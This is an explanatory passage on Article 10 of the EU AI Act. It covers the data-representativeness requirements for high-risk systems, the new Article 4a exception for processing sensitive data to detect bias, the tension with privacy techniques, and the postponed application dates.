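European law ties representativeness to a stated purpose. Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many hiring tools and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Data used for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose, and complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Where applicable, the data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the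 system to be used.

The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. A detector for Danish hospitals therefore needs data suited to those hospitals rather than to the whole world. Several datasets can meet the standard together even if none does alone. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

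The article requires only that data be "sufficiently" representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors, and it sets no numerical threshold for representativeness. The Commission's non-binding summary leaves out both qualifiers.

The provider, the company or other body that develops the system and puts it on the market, decides the intended purpose under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider could describe a narrow purpose and so need less varied data. However, its sales material counts as part of the description, so it can't safely promise customers more than its instructions do.

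To check for bias against an ethnic group, a provider may need to know people's ethnicity, which European data-protection law restricts. Paragraph 5 of Article 10 used to contain an exception for this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under conditions such as these:

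- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The provider restricts access and uses strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Nobody outside gets access to the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Article 4a also allows organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, to do this under the same safeguards. It doesn't require them to look for bias. The exception partly answers Hooker's objection that developers lack the necessary labels, but developers still have to decide which attributes to check.

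Privacy protections may still work against efforts to reduce bias. Under Recital 67 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. One such technique, differential privacy, can lower a model's accuracy for under-represented groups.

As of December 2026, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly,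 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a skewed research dataset comes under Article 10 only when a provider uses it to build a high-risk system.
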